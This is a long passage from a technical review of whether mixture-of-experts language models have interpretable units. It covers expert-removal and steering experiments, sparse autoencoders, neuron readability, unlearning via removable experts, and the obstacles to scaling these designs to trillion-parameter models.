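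An earlier attempt to make a model's units interpretable by design gives some reason to take the objection seriously. *Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, introduced SoLU, one of the activation functions that did poorly in the chess comparison. According to the summary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, SoLU raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis from 35% to 60%. But it may have made some features that were already hard to interpret even harder to find.

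### What SAEs leave out

The matching weakness of SAEs is reconstruction error, and the usual way of reporting it makes it look small. Researchers often give the share of the loss that an SAE recovers:

(L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the SAE inserted, and L₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. Yang and colleagues found that inserting an SAE into GPT-2 small raised its perplexity on OpenWebText from 22.83 to 31.60, or its loss from 3.13 to 3.45. If zeroing the activations left the model assigning equal probability to each of its 50,257 tokens, L₀ would be 10.82 and the SAE would have recovered 96% of the loss. Yang and colleagues report about that figure for their SAE, even though it raised perplexity by 38%.

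Extrapolating from scaling laws, Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs from about 2024 into a model's residual stream usually degraded its predictions to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several SAEs, which could degrade the predictions further.

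Reconstruction error at least measures how much a sparse autoencoder misses. Experts have no equivalent error, so if they carry extra meanings in combination, a researcher can't detect this from the layer's arithmetic.

SAEs also don't provide a unique list of units. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and a larger one may split a latent for a broad concept into several narrower ones. The designers of an MoE model make a similar choice before training, and retraining can produce different experts. But a trained MoE model has only one set of experts, so everyone who studies it works with the same ones.

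### The case for ordinary neurons

Research from late 2026 suggests that ordinary neurons may be readable enough to make both experts and sparse autoencoder latents less necessary as units of analysis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Dense and MoE models looked roughly similar.

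The estimate depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He regards this as one idea extending to related ones, but a stricter reader might count several concepts. He also notes that the percentage changes with how many weak activations one includes. His *Titanic* neuron, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

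*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the name "John" both in questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote one of the Gospels. Someone who looked only at the inputs would call it polysemantic, although its output is the same name each time. Single-neuron experts also write along one fixed direction, so the same distinction between inputs and outputs applies to them.

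Shone and Dunlap's companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the neurons inside the experts of an ordinary MoE model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single function or one function that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Given a neuron's description, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. However, the passages that didn't activate the neuron were random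 text, so the test would not catch a description that was slightly too broad.

In a reply posted as *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the removal test on 23 models and reports that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. To stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. Even if each neuron had one clear meaning, nobody could read a list that long for every token.

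The reply also examined why neurons in experts look so selective. In two MoE models, the neurons' strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router had sent to them. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, rather than the router, sorted the tokens. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens, which may help explain why Herbst and colleagues found an advantage for MoE neurons and Cammarata did not. This check did not include the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

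Older evidence is less favorable to neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than the principal components of the activations (the directions along which they vary most). Cammarata blames architectural flaws for similar problems in the later layers of InceptionV1, another early image model. After he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. By this account, architecture greatly affects how interpretable neurons are, but improving it doesn't require experts.

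If these findings hold up, they weaken the case for MoE-X, PEER and Monet more than the case for MoWE. The first three are designed to produce cleaner units inside the feed-forward layer, where ordinary neurons may already be fairly clean, while MoWE is designed to make the layer's output readable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition occurs in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, and not in the neurons. Interpreting the residual stream would then still require SAEs or a design such as MoWE.

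MoWE might also leave fewer units to interpret. It has 722 active coordinates per token across its 19 layers, while the dense model with similar compute uses 8,645 neurons. But each coordinate combines eight hidden units, so there are fewer units to interpret only if one label can cover all eight.

The published scores don't show whether MoWE's experts are easier to describe than the neurons of the dense model they beat. Mankash and colleagues scored that model's 768 output coordinates in each layer, but not its 455 hidden neurons. Earlier comparisons with SAE latents had also used the feed-forward layer's output coordinates to stand in for neurons, but Arora and colleagues found the neurons themselves to be as sparse a basis as the latents. The experts' advantage may therefore not hold against the dense model's hidden neurons.

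## Does switching an expert off remove only what it is said to hold?

A description of an expert can be accurate even if the model doesn't need that expert. An expert could run on every sentence about chemistry while three others do the same work, so removing it would change nothing. Even when Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences from an expert's label, they measured the expert's contribution without removing it.

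### What a removal test needs to show

If an expert holds only the ability it is labeled with, switching it off should weaken that ability more than switching off randomly chosen experts would, and should leave other abilities intact. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) adds a stricter comparison for individual facts by switching off the experts linked to one question and then asking a different one. If the model fails that question too, the experts have a broader role in answering questions.

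How much a model uses an expert is a poor guide to the effect of removing it. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) ranked the experts active on a token by statistics such as how often each one runs, then compared the effects of removing the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked. They tried four statistics at five layers in each of three ordinary MoE models. None of the statistics reliably predicted which removal would hurt more. In the early and middle layers of OLMoE that they tested, removing seven of a layer's eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats, or about 9% in perplexity. In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155 nats.

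*Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that process images. Removing the 123 experts that Gemma-4-26B-A4B used only for images lowered its average score on five tests by one point, the same drop as removing 123 random experts. The label "images only" accurately described when these experts ran, but the model performed almost as well without them.

### Monet's subject experts

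Park and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions into 14 subjects and assigned a Monet expert to a subject if its average routing probability there was at least twice as high as in any other subject. For example, an expert that averaged 0.04 on biology and 0.015 on health, its second-highest subject, would count as a biology expert. If it averaged 0.025 on health, it would belong to no subject. The researchers then switched off all the experts for one subject and retested the model on all 14.

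The 1.4B model has about 1.57 million experts across its six groups of layers. Park and colleagues removed between 11,045 experts (for the category "other") and 118,407 (for history), averaging about 2% of the total. For comparison, they also removed OLMoE's most activated expert for each subject, neurons from a dense model, and SAE latents from Gemma 2. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the 14 subjects.

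| Model and units removed | Chosen subject | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Monet, experts | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| OLMoE, experts | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| Dense model, neurons | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 2, SAE latents (compared with Gemma 2 alone) | −4.2 | −4.0 |
| Gemma 2, SAE latents (compared with Gemma 2 with SAEs inserted) | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Monet's removals were by far the most selective. The SAE baseline looks indiscriminate mainly because inserting the SAEs lowered Gemma's score by 3.9 points before any latents were suppressed. Suppressing the latents then had almost no effect, even on the chosen subject, so this comparison is weak evidence of how selective a successful removal with SAEs would be.

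Monet's removals were also partial. The model averaged 35.2% on these questions, where guessing would score 25%, so a drop of 2.7 points is about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Chemistry fell from 29.6% to 24.1%, which is no better than chance. History fell only from 39.3% to 37.2%, although it lost the most experts. The drops in mathematics and engineering mean very little, because mathematics was already near chance at 25.3% and engineering's 4.1-point drop amounts to six of 145 questions.

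Park and colleagues don't report removing random sets of Monet's experts, but the experts for other subjects serve as a partial control. Removing the 118,407 history experts lowered the biology score by 0.5 points, while removing the 39,551 biology experts lowered it by 4.7, so the number of experts can't explain the difference. However, the biology experts were the most active on biology questions, so removing them would disrupt more of the computation there regardless of what they contributed. A fairer control would be a random set of experts with the same total gate on biology text.

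### Programming languages

The results for programming languages are much stronger. Park and colleagues applied the same rule to a 1.4B Monet trained on code. The scores below are the percentage of problems where at least one of 100 attempts passed the tests.

| Language | Experts removed | Score before | Score after | Average change in the other five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 57,162 | 31.6 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
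| C++ | 64,619 | 27.4 | 12.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | 81,945 | 28.7 | 8.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 175,082 | 30.4 | 21.3 | −1.4 |
| Lua | 48,621 | 17.0 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| PHP | 53,336 | 28.2 | 1.6 | −1.1 |

Python, Lua and PHP almost disappeared, with little damage elsewhere. What the model lost is less clear. In one example, the model without its Python experts continues a Python function with shell commands that start a web server. In another, it writes a C-style main function. The model may have lost the ability to write Python, or to detect that the code should be in Python, while keeping the ability to solve the problem.

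### Toxicity

Park and colleagues measured the correlation between each expert's gate and the toxicity of the text, then removed the experts whose correlation exceeded a threshold. On the toxic prompts from a standard test, the original model had a 92.6% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Removing 4.1% of the experts reduced this to 76.8% and left average benchmark accuracy at 47.8%. Removing 14.4% reduced it to 56.4%, and accuracy fell to 46.7%.

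The larger removal used a threshold of 0.05 for correlation with toxicity, and a correlation that weak accounts for only 0.25% of the variation in an expert's gate. Many of the removed experts probably do other things most of the time. One expert with a much higher correlation, which Park and colleagues label "Disease", responds to claims that products cure or prevent illnesses. Its correlation is 0.34, almost the same as the 0.35 of the expert labeled "Idiot". Removing it might make the model less offensive but also worse at writing about health.

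Every removal test leaves open what else the expert did. If toxicity falls when an expert is switched off, that expert contributed to toxicity, but it may also have contributed to many other things. Tests of other abilities reveal side effects only on the abilities they cover. Even then, an average over eight benchmarks could easily hide the loss of one narrow skill.

### Turning an expert up

Strengthening an expert, like removing it, can test its label. If Monet's "Bayesian" expert has the right label, raising its gate should steer the model toward Bayesian statistics. This is awkward in Monet because raising the gate of one part strengthens every expert that includes it. Calculating every expert's gate separately, as Park and colleagues did for removal, avoids this problem but takes far more memory.

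One suggestion is to train a version of Monet in which each head selects a single expert. If a head chose bottom part 12 and top part 40, it would run only expert (12, 40), and a researcher could replace that expert with expert (7, 93) without changing any other expert's gate. The model could still combine concepts by using several heads. But a layer with eight heads would run at most eight experts per token, and it is unclear how much this would reduce accuracy.

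Ternovtsii and Bilak tested both strengthening and weakening experts in their small models with single-neuron experts. They strengthened an expert by moving the token's position in the router's space toward the expert's centroid. Steering toward an expert for time words raised the probability of such words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts, some of them unrelated to time. For a geographic expert, the median increase was 56% over 39 prompts.

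These effects can't be attributed to one expert alone, because moving the token toward one expert changes the score of every expert in the layer. In one test, steering toward the time expert raised the probability of time words by 567%, but steering toward the time and geographic experts together raised it by only 41%. The interference was much weaker when the experts were in different layers.

Blocking a single expert gave mixed results.

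| Category of the blocked expert | Change in the category's probability |
|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% |
| Geography | −23.2% |
| Discourse words, such as "moreover" | −0.4% |
| Numbers | 0.0% |

Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute the last two results to the experts rarely running on the test prompts. Blocking random experts had no measurable effect, but this is a weak control because only 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts run on each token, so a random expert would almost never have been running. Blocking a random one of the 12 would be a better comparison. Removing the expert with the highest gate, whatever its label, could have a large effect. After "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", doing so cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%.

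### Moving "degrees" to a rectangle

Mankash and colleagues labeled the coordinates of their Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE) model before choosing examples to study. They then traced why it completes "A right angle is 90" with "degrees", and found a chain of four coordinates with labels such as "measurement numbers". Setting all four to zero lowered the score of "degrees" by 1.79 logits. They also zeroed 1,000 random sets of active coordinates from the same layers, and 95% of these tests lowered the score by less than 0.15 logits.

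Yet the probability of "degrees" fell only from 71.5% to 67.0%. Probabilities depend on the differences between words' scores, and if "degrees" alone had lost 1.79 logits, its probability would have fallen to about 30%. The competing words must therefore have lost about 1.58 logits as a group, so most of the chain's effect was not specific to "degrees". The comparison with random coordinates could not show this because it used only the score of "degrees".

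Mankash and colleagues next took the seven largest positive coordinate values from the angle prompt, multiplied them by 1.5, and added them to the prompt "A rectangle has four". The probability of the correct answer, "sides", fell from 22.6% to 0.7%, while "degrees" rose from 166th place to first, with a probability of 9.8%. None of 500 random sets with the same values in the same layers did this. The coordinates can evidently push the model toward an angle-related word in an unrelated sentence. But the researchers chose the example and the multiplier while building the case study, and they acknowledge that their significance tests don't correct for these choices.

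### Steering toward refusal

Other researchers have found that switching small sets of experts on or off can change the safety behavior of MoE models. Mankash and colleagues used coordinates to detect hazardous requests and to steer the model toward refusing them. The test requests came in matched pairs, such as how to build a bomb and how to build a wooden birdhouse. A classifier using 15 coordinates flagged 99 of 100 hazardous requests and 8 of 100 benign ones. Whenever it flagged a request, the researchers added a fixed set of seven coordinate values taken from one example of a refusal.

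The model then refused 99 of the 100 hazardous requests and nine of the benign ones, one of which it had also refused without steering. In a dense model, the same procedure detected 86 hazardous requests, but the steering added no refusals. When added to all 100 hazardous requests, random sets of MoWE coordinates produced an average of 6.8 refusals, compared with 100 for the chosen set.

Every response began with "I am", and the researchers counted it as a refusal if the most likely next word was "unable", "sorry", "not" or "afraid". In all 99 successful cases the word was "not". Six of the seven steering coordinates have labels related to negation, contractions, auxiliary verbs or similar function words. The researchers therefore showed good control over whether "not" follows "I am", but they didn't check whether the rest of the response would withhold the instructions.

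### Removing half the experts for one task

Developers often prune experts from ordinary models to save memory, which also tests the effects of removing experts on a large scale. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) ran models on sample text and scored each expert by the average size of its gated output on the tokens where it ran. They then removed the lowest-scoring half. The table shows accuracy before and after pruning when the sample text was code (plus tool use for the two largest models).

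| Model | Coding before | Coding after | Multiple choice before | Multiple choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.558 | 0.541 | 0.721 | 0.503 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.580 | 0.515 | 0.747 | 0.554 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.636 | 0.619 | 0.750 | 0.692 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.631 | 0.624 | 0.780 | 0.643 |

Pruning usually harmed coding less than general knowledge. When Lasby and colleagues used general web text as the sample instead, coding accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to zero. The experts a model can do without therefore depend on the task. But the experts left after pruning for code don't hold only code, since the pruned Qwen3-30B-A3B still answered half the multiple-choice questions correctly.

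The method of choosing experts also mattered. Removing the least frequently used half of Qwen3-Coder-480B's experts reduced its coding score to 0.010. This is hard to reconcile with Engmann and colleagues' argument that pruning succeeds because early layers are so redundant that most selection rules work equally well. However, they removed experts from one layer at a time, and small losses in each layer could add up when half the experts are removed from every layer.

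Zhou and colleagues removed neurons inside experts rather than whole experts. Removing the 10% most important to a domain reduced coding and mathematics scores to close to zero, while removing a random 10% lowered scores by at most 15.9 points on any task. The choice of neurons clearly mattered, but this comparison alone doesn't show that the selected neurons served only one domain.

### Is the knowledge gone or only bypassed?

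A model that stops giving an answer may still store the information. When Park and colleagues switched off a Monet expert, its weights stayed in the model because other experts share its two parts. With further training, the router might therefore reach the same knowledge through different pairs of parts. The researchers' removal tests did not cover this possibility.

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well removal survives further training. Their method, REX, copies the experts that a finished MoE model uses much more on hazardous text than on general text, and adds the copies to the model as new experts. It then trains the model so that hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the original ones, though both kinds of text train the router. The researchers then delete the new experts and apply a conventional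 unlearning method to what remains.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 83.2% on a test of hazardous biology knowledge before any unlearning. The best conventional unlearning method lowered the score to 44.1%, but ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens brought it back to 78.3%, so most of the knowledge that seemed to have been removed was evidently still in the model. REX, which deletes experts trained to hold this knowledge, had a more lasting effect. It lowered the score to 32.4%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 42.8%.

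Some hazardous knowledge also remained after REX, both in the original experts and in parameters that its relocation training doesn't change, such as those in the attention layers. Ordinary fine-tuning is a milder test than a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge. Because REX trains experts to be removable, its success doesn't imply that an expert in an ordinary model can be deleted as cleanly.

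## Do the findings hold in the largest models?

The studies that labeled whole experts used models with fewer than about 50 billion parameters, while the largest open-weight models now have more than a trillion. Whether experts in these larger models are readable is a separate question from whether anyone could train a design such as PEER or Monet at that size.

### Expert counts in current models

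The table leaves out shared experts, which run on every token. Qwen3-30B-A3B is included for comparison, since several of the labeling studies used it.

| Model | Total parameters | Experts per layer | Active per token | Routing sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 128 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B | 256 | 6 | 2.3% |
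| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 671B | 256 | 8 | 3.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.0T | 384 | 8 | 2.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05T | 128 | 4 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 384 | 6 | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 896 | 16 | 1.8% |

The DeepSeek-V4 figures come from the developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *CIPHER-MoE* (2026) lists the same expert counts and also gives those for DeepSeek-V3. The Kimi K3 figures come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. The expert counts for Kimi K2 and Mistral Large 4 come from secondary sources, Guo (2025) and Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*.

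Routing in the largest models is far sparser than in Mixtral, which ran a quarter of its experts on each token, but the experts are still large. A Kimi K3 expert has 3,072 neurons and about 33 million parameters. A model's size is a poor guide to its number of experts. Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K2 each have about a trillion parameters, but one has three times as many experts per layer as the other.

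The first few MoE layers of DeepSeek-V4 use hash routing, in which a fixed formula assigns experts according to the token's ID number, not its meaning. If the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens and each went to six experts, each of the 384 experts would receive about 1,560 tokens. Because these tokens would have no shared meaning to find, a lookup table could predict the routing perfectly but no short description could.

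Hardware can also affect the choice of experts. DeepSeek-V3 could send each token to only a limited number of machines, so an expert might run partly because it was stored on the same machine as other high-scoring experts. DeepSeek-V4 removed this limit.

### Word senses in DeepSeek-R1

In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested whether routing in DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models depends on a word's meaning. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that shared a word, used in either the same sense or different senses. They asked each model to define the word in each sentence, supplied the start of its reasoning up to the word itself, and recorded which experts ran.

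Because chance overlap differs between models, they scored each layer as

(observed overlap − expected overlap) / (maximum overlap − expected overlap)

R1 runs eight of 256 experts, so two random choices share 8²/256 = 0.25 experts on average. If two sentences share five experts, the score is (5 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25), or about 0.61. Mixtral runs two of eight experts, so two random choices share 0.5 on average, and two sentences that share one expert score 0.33.

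In all three models, pairs with the same sense shared more experts than pairs with different senses, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. The t-statistics, which compare the difference with the variation between pairs, were 7.8 for Mixtral-8x7B, 11.1 for Mixtral-8x22B and 12.1 for R1. If half the pairs had the same sense, these correspond to differences of about 0.49, 0.70 and 0.77 standard deviations.

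The results are good evidence that routing in a very large model depends on context. They are weaker evidence for the title's claim that this dependence appears with scale. Most of the increase in the gap is between the two Mixtral models, which have the same number of experts per layer. R1 has 32 times as many as Mixtral-8x22B, but its gap is only slightly larger. R1 also chooses eight experts per layer instead of two, which makes its overlap less noisy and could widen the standardized gap even if meaning affected routing no more strongly than in Mixtral. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of expert count and training.

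The test also compares sets of experts and doesn't examine what any one expert handles. The router could send the two senses of "bank" to different experts even if each one also processed many unrelated topics.

In a second experiment, R1 played a simulated science game in which it had to tune a reactor. Olson and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the router's inputs in layer 7 and looked for experts that ran on the tokens activating a given latent. One latent was active on "Wait", "bet", "probably" and "attempt", and a few experts ran on most of these tokens. The researchers concluded that experts specialize in kinds of reasoning.

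Their printed examples suggest a simpler explanation, which is that experts 15 and 89 may run on much of the text from this game. Both are among the five most common experts for every token listed under the latents for "hypothesis", "approach", "consider" and "so". The tokens under "approach" include "floor" and "puts", which have little to do with reasoning. Comparing each latent's experts with those that ran on random tokens from the game would help settle this.

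### Super experts

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found a few experts that are essential to a model but have no obvious subject. They identified these super experts by their extremely large internal outputs. A super expert must be in one of the early layers where the residual stream first acquires huge values, and its largest output must be in the top 0.5% of all experts and more than a tenth of the highest in the model.

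They found ten super experts among the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1, three in Qwen3-30B-A3B and one in Mixtral-8x7B. The table shows what happened when they removed R1's ten super experts or ten random experts.

| Test | Full model | Super experts removed | Random experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five benchmarks | 75.64 | 1.81 | 75.53 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.60 | 4.00 | 98.00 |
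| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.44 | 0.00 | 62.37 |
| Perplexity on WikiText-2 | 3.33 | 5.18 | 3.35 |

Without the super experts, R1 could still predict ordinary text moderately well but could hardly solve any problems. Su and colleagues trace the damage to attention sinks, tokens that attract much of the attention even when they contain little relevant information. The super experts write huge values at these positions, and the attention layers rely on those values. The same experts qualified on web text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics and code, and further training after pre-training didn't change which experts qualified.

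A super expert may therefore have one clear function unrelated to the subject of the text. Herbst and colleagues' labeling method would probably miss this function. Their labels come from the passages that produce an expert's largest outputs, so a label might describe the tokens that happen to serve as sinks without explaining why the outputs matter.

Super experts also complicate removal tests. If a researcher removed 100 "chemistry" experts from R1 and one of them was a super expert, the model might fail at chemistry for reasons unrelated to chemistry. Testing the model on other subjects would reveal the problem, but the researcher would need to leave the super expert in place and repeat the test to learn anything about the other 99.

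Some other studies have reached this scale without labeling experts. Lasby and colleagues pruned experts from Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B and tested what the models could do without them. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) studies the residual stream rather than the experts, covering every layer of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on about 524,000 tokens of web text. DeepSeek-V4 divides that stream into four parallel ones, so methods that measure what an expert adds to a single stream would need to be adapted.

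### Sparser routing and more features

Herbst and colleagues expect the trend toward more experts, with a smaller share of them active, to make models more monosemantic. *RouterInterp* argues that each expert has to handle several micro-domains, which is a reason to doubt that whole experts will become more monosemantic. Larger models probably represent more features, so experts could become more mixed if the number of features grows faster than the number of experts.

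A layer of Kimi K3 has about 48 times as many parameters as a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, but only seven times as many experts. If the smaller layer represented 100,000 features, that would be about 780 per expert. (For scale, the *RouterInterp* dictionary for gpt-oss-20b had 131,072 latents, a size the researchers chose.) The number per expert in the larger layer would depend on how quickly the number of features grows with layer size.

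| Growth in features | Features in the larger layer | Features per expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 112 |
| 7 times, like the experts | 700,000 | 781 |
| 48 times, like the parameters | 4,800,000 | 5,357 |

Since seven is close to the square root of 48, experts would become less mixed only if the number of features grew more slowly than the square root of the number of parameters. Even if the number of features didn't grow at all, each expert would have more than a hundred, which could all belong to one broad topic but would be too many for a single narrow concept.

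Load balancing sets a similar limit because it pushes each expert toward an equal share of tokens. In Kimi K3 that share would be 1.8%, and most concepts a person could name are rarer than that.

The two predictions are compatible because one is about neurons and the other is about experts. A Kimi K3 layer has about 2.75 million neurons, so it could give each of a million features its own neuron, but each expert would still contain about 1,100 features. Sparser routing could therefore make neurons cleaner without making experts simple enough to describe with a short label.

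Repeating Herbst and colleagues' probing test on Kimi K3 would not settle whether the findings hold in the largest models, because the test's bias toward models with many experts would be even stronger. An average expert would receive only about 22 test tokens per concept. If the best neuron in every expert were right 90% of the time, roughly 8,000 of the model's 82,432 experts would get a perfect score by luck.

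### Combinations and paths

If a single expert covers many topics, the set of experts that run together may be easier to interpret. Mistral Large 4 has about 10.7 million possible sets of four experts in each layer, and Kimi K3 has about 7 × 10³³ possible sets of 16, which is more than enough for every feature to have its own set.

Wang and colleagues, who described the standing committees, argue that in layers with 64 or more experts, activity is usually too spread out for researchers to study experts one at a time. They propose studying groups of experts instead. The word-sense results for R1 fit this idea, since they also rely on the overlap between sets of experts.

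A path is a combination of experts across layers. Suppose an expert in layer 10 handles both spices and C preprocessor directives. In layer 11, one expert handles spices and medieval history, and another handles preprocessor directives and tennis. A token that goes to the layer 10 expert and then to the spices-and-history expert is probably about spices, although you couldn't tell this from either expert alone.

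The path in this example identifies the topic but doesn't show that the two experts do anything special together. To test that, researchers would need to remove both experts together, as with pairs of experts within a layer. They would also need to find paths that recur often enough to be worth labeling, since most possible paths would never occur.

The readable unit could also be smaller than an expert. Zhou and colleagues found that, within an expert, two samples of text from the same domain shared more of their most important neurons than chance would predict. In models of up to 35 billion parameters, the overlap was on average 22 to 40 percentage points higher than if the same number of neurons had been picked at random from each expert. The importance rankings also barely changed between stages of post-training, with a median correlation of at least 0.997, so neuron labels for a base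 model might remain useful for the finished assistant.

### Building readable experts at this scale

Models designed around very small or interpretable experts are still far smaller than the largest models. The largest Monet that Park and colleagues trained has 4.1 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 680 times as many. Berges and colleagues put PEER layers in a model with a 1.3-billion-parameter base. The medium MoE-X language model uses 555 million parameters per token, and the main Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE) model has 274 million in total.

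Storage is no longer the main obstacle to PEER. At Kimi K3's width of 7,168, a million single-neuron experts would take about 15 billion parameters per layer, half as many as a Kimi K3 layer already has. Kimi K3 also has more than a million neurons per layer, but its router switches them in blocks of 3,072, while PEER selects them one by one.

Selecting neurons individually makes poor use of hardware. AI chips can do hundreds of multiplications in the time they take to read one number from memory, so they are efficient only if they use each weight for many tokens. In a batch of 8,192 tokens, an average Kimi K3 expert receives 146, so the chip can read each weight once and use it 146 times. In the same batch, an average expert in a million-expert PEER layer receives one token.

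Larger batches would help. *RouterInterp* notes that OLMoE trained on batches of 4 million tokens, which would give each PEER expert almost 500 tokens. But tokens also have to travel between the processors that hold the experts. Each Kimi K3 expert does 9,216 multiplications for every number it receives, while a PEER expert does two. A PEER layer could therefore spend nearly all its time moving data, unless most of a token's experts were on the same processor.

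Communication is already a bottleneck with large experts. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulates Kimi K3 on 192 combinations of hardware and software settings. On average, communication took 1.16 of the task's 1.29 seconds, or 89%. The average includes some poor settings, and the fastest run took 0.23 seconds, so good engineering can reduce the delay considerably.

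A model can have more experts if each one is narrower. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a version of this, LatentMoE, in which a shared matrix halves the width of the token's vector before the experts process it. The model can then have 256 experts and run 16, instead of having 128 and running eight, with about the same number of parameters and amount of computation. Kimi K3 also has experts that work at half the model's width.

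The version in *Youtu-VL 2.0* makes individual experts harder to study because it rescales the experts' combined output to a standard size. Suppose two experts output (3, 0) and (0, 4). After rescaling, the total is about (0.85, 1.13). If a researcher removes the second expert, the first one's contribution rises from 0.85 to 1.41, even though its output before rescaling is still (3, 0). A removal test would have to keep the original scale to measure the second expert's effect alone.

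The best expert size for performance also seems to be well above one neuron. The models in the table have granularities between 4 and 16, and the scaling law of Krajewski and colleagues predicts little further improvement from raising granularity to PEER's 128. DeepSeek even reduced the number of active experts from eight in V3 to six in V4. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* says developers are now asking whether adding experts keeps lowering the loss when active parameters stay fixed. Adding experts in this way would make routing sparser without making the experts much smaller.

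MoWE would have a different problem, because its active experts could write to only a small share of the output coordinates. If 896 experts divided Kimi K3's 7,168 output coordinates equally, each would have eight, and the 16 active experts could write to 128 per layer, or 1.8%. The share was 5% in the model that Mankash and colleagues trained, which already predicted text considerably worse than a standard MoE model.

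MoE-X looks easiest to scale because it keeps experts of ordinary size and changes only their activation function and the router. On chess, the switch to ReLU accounted for most of the benefit of the two changes, so a developer could try ReLU alone in a large model. However, the chess test used only eight experts per layer.
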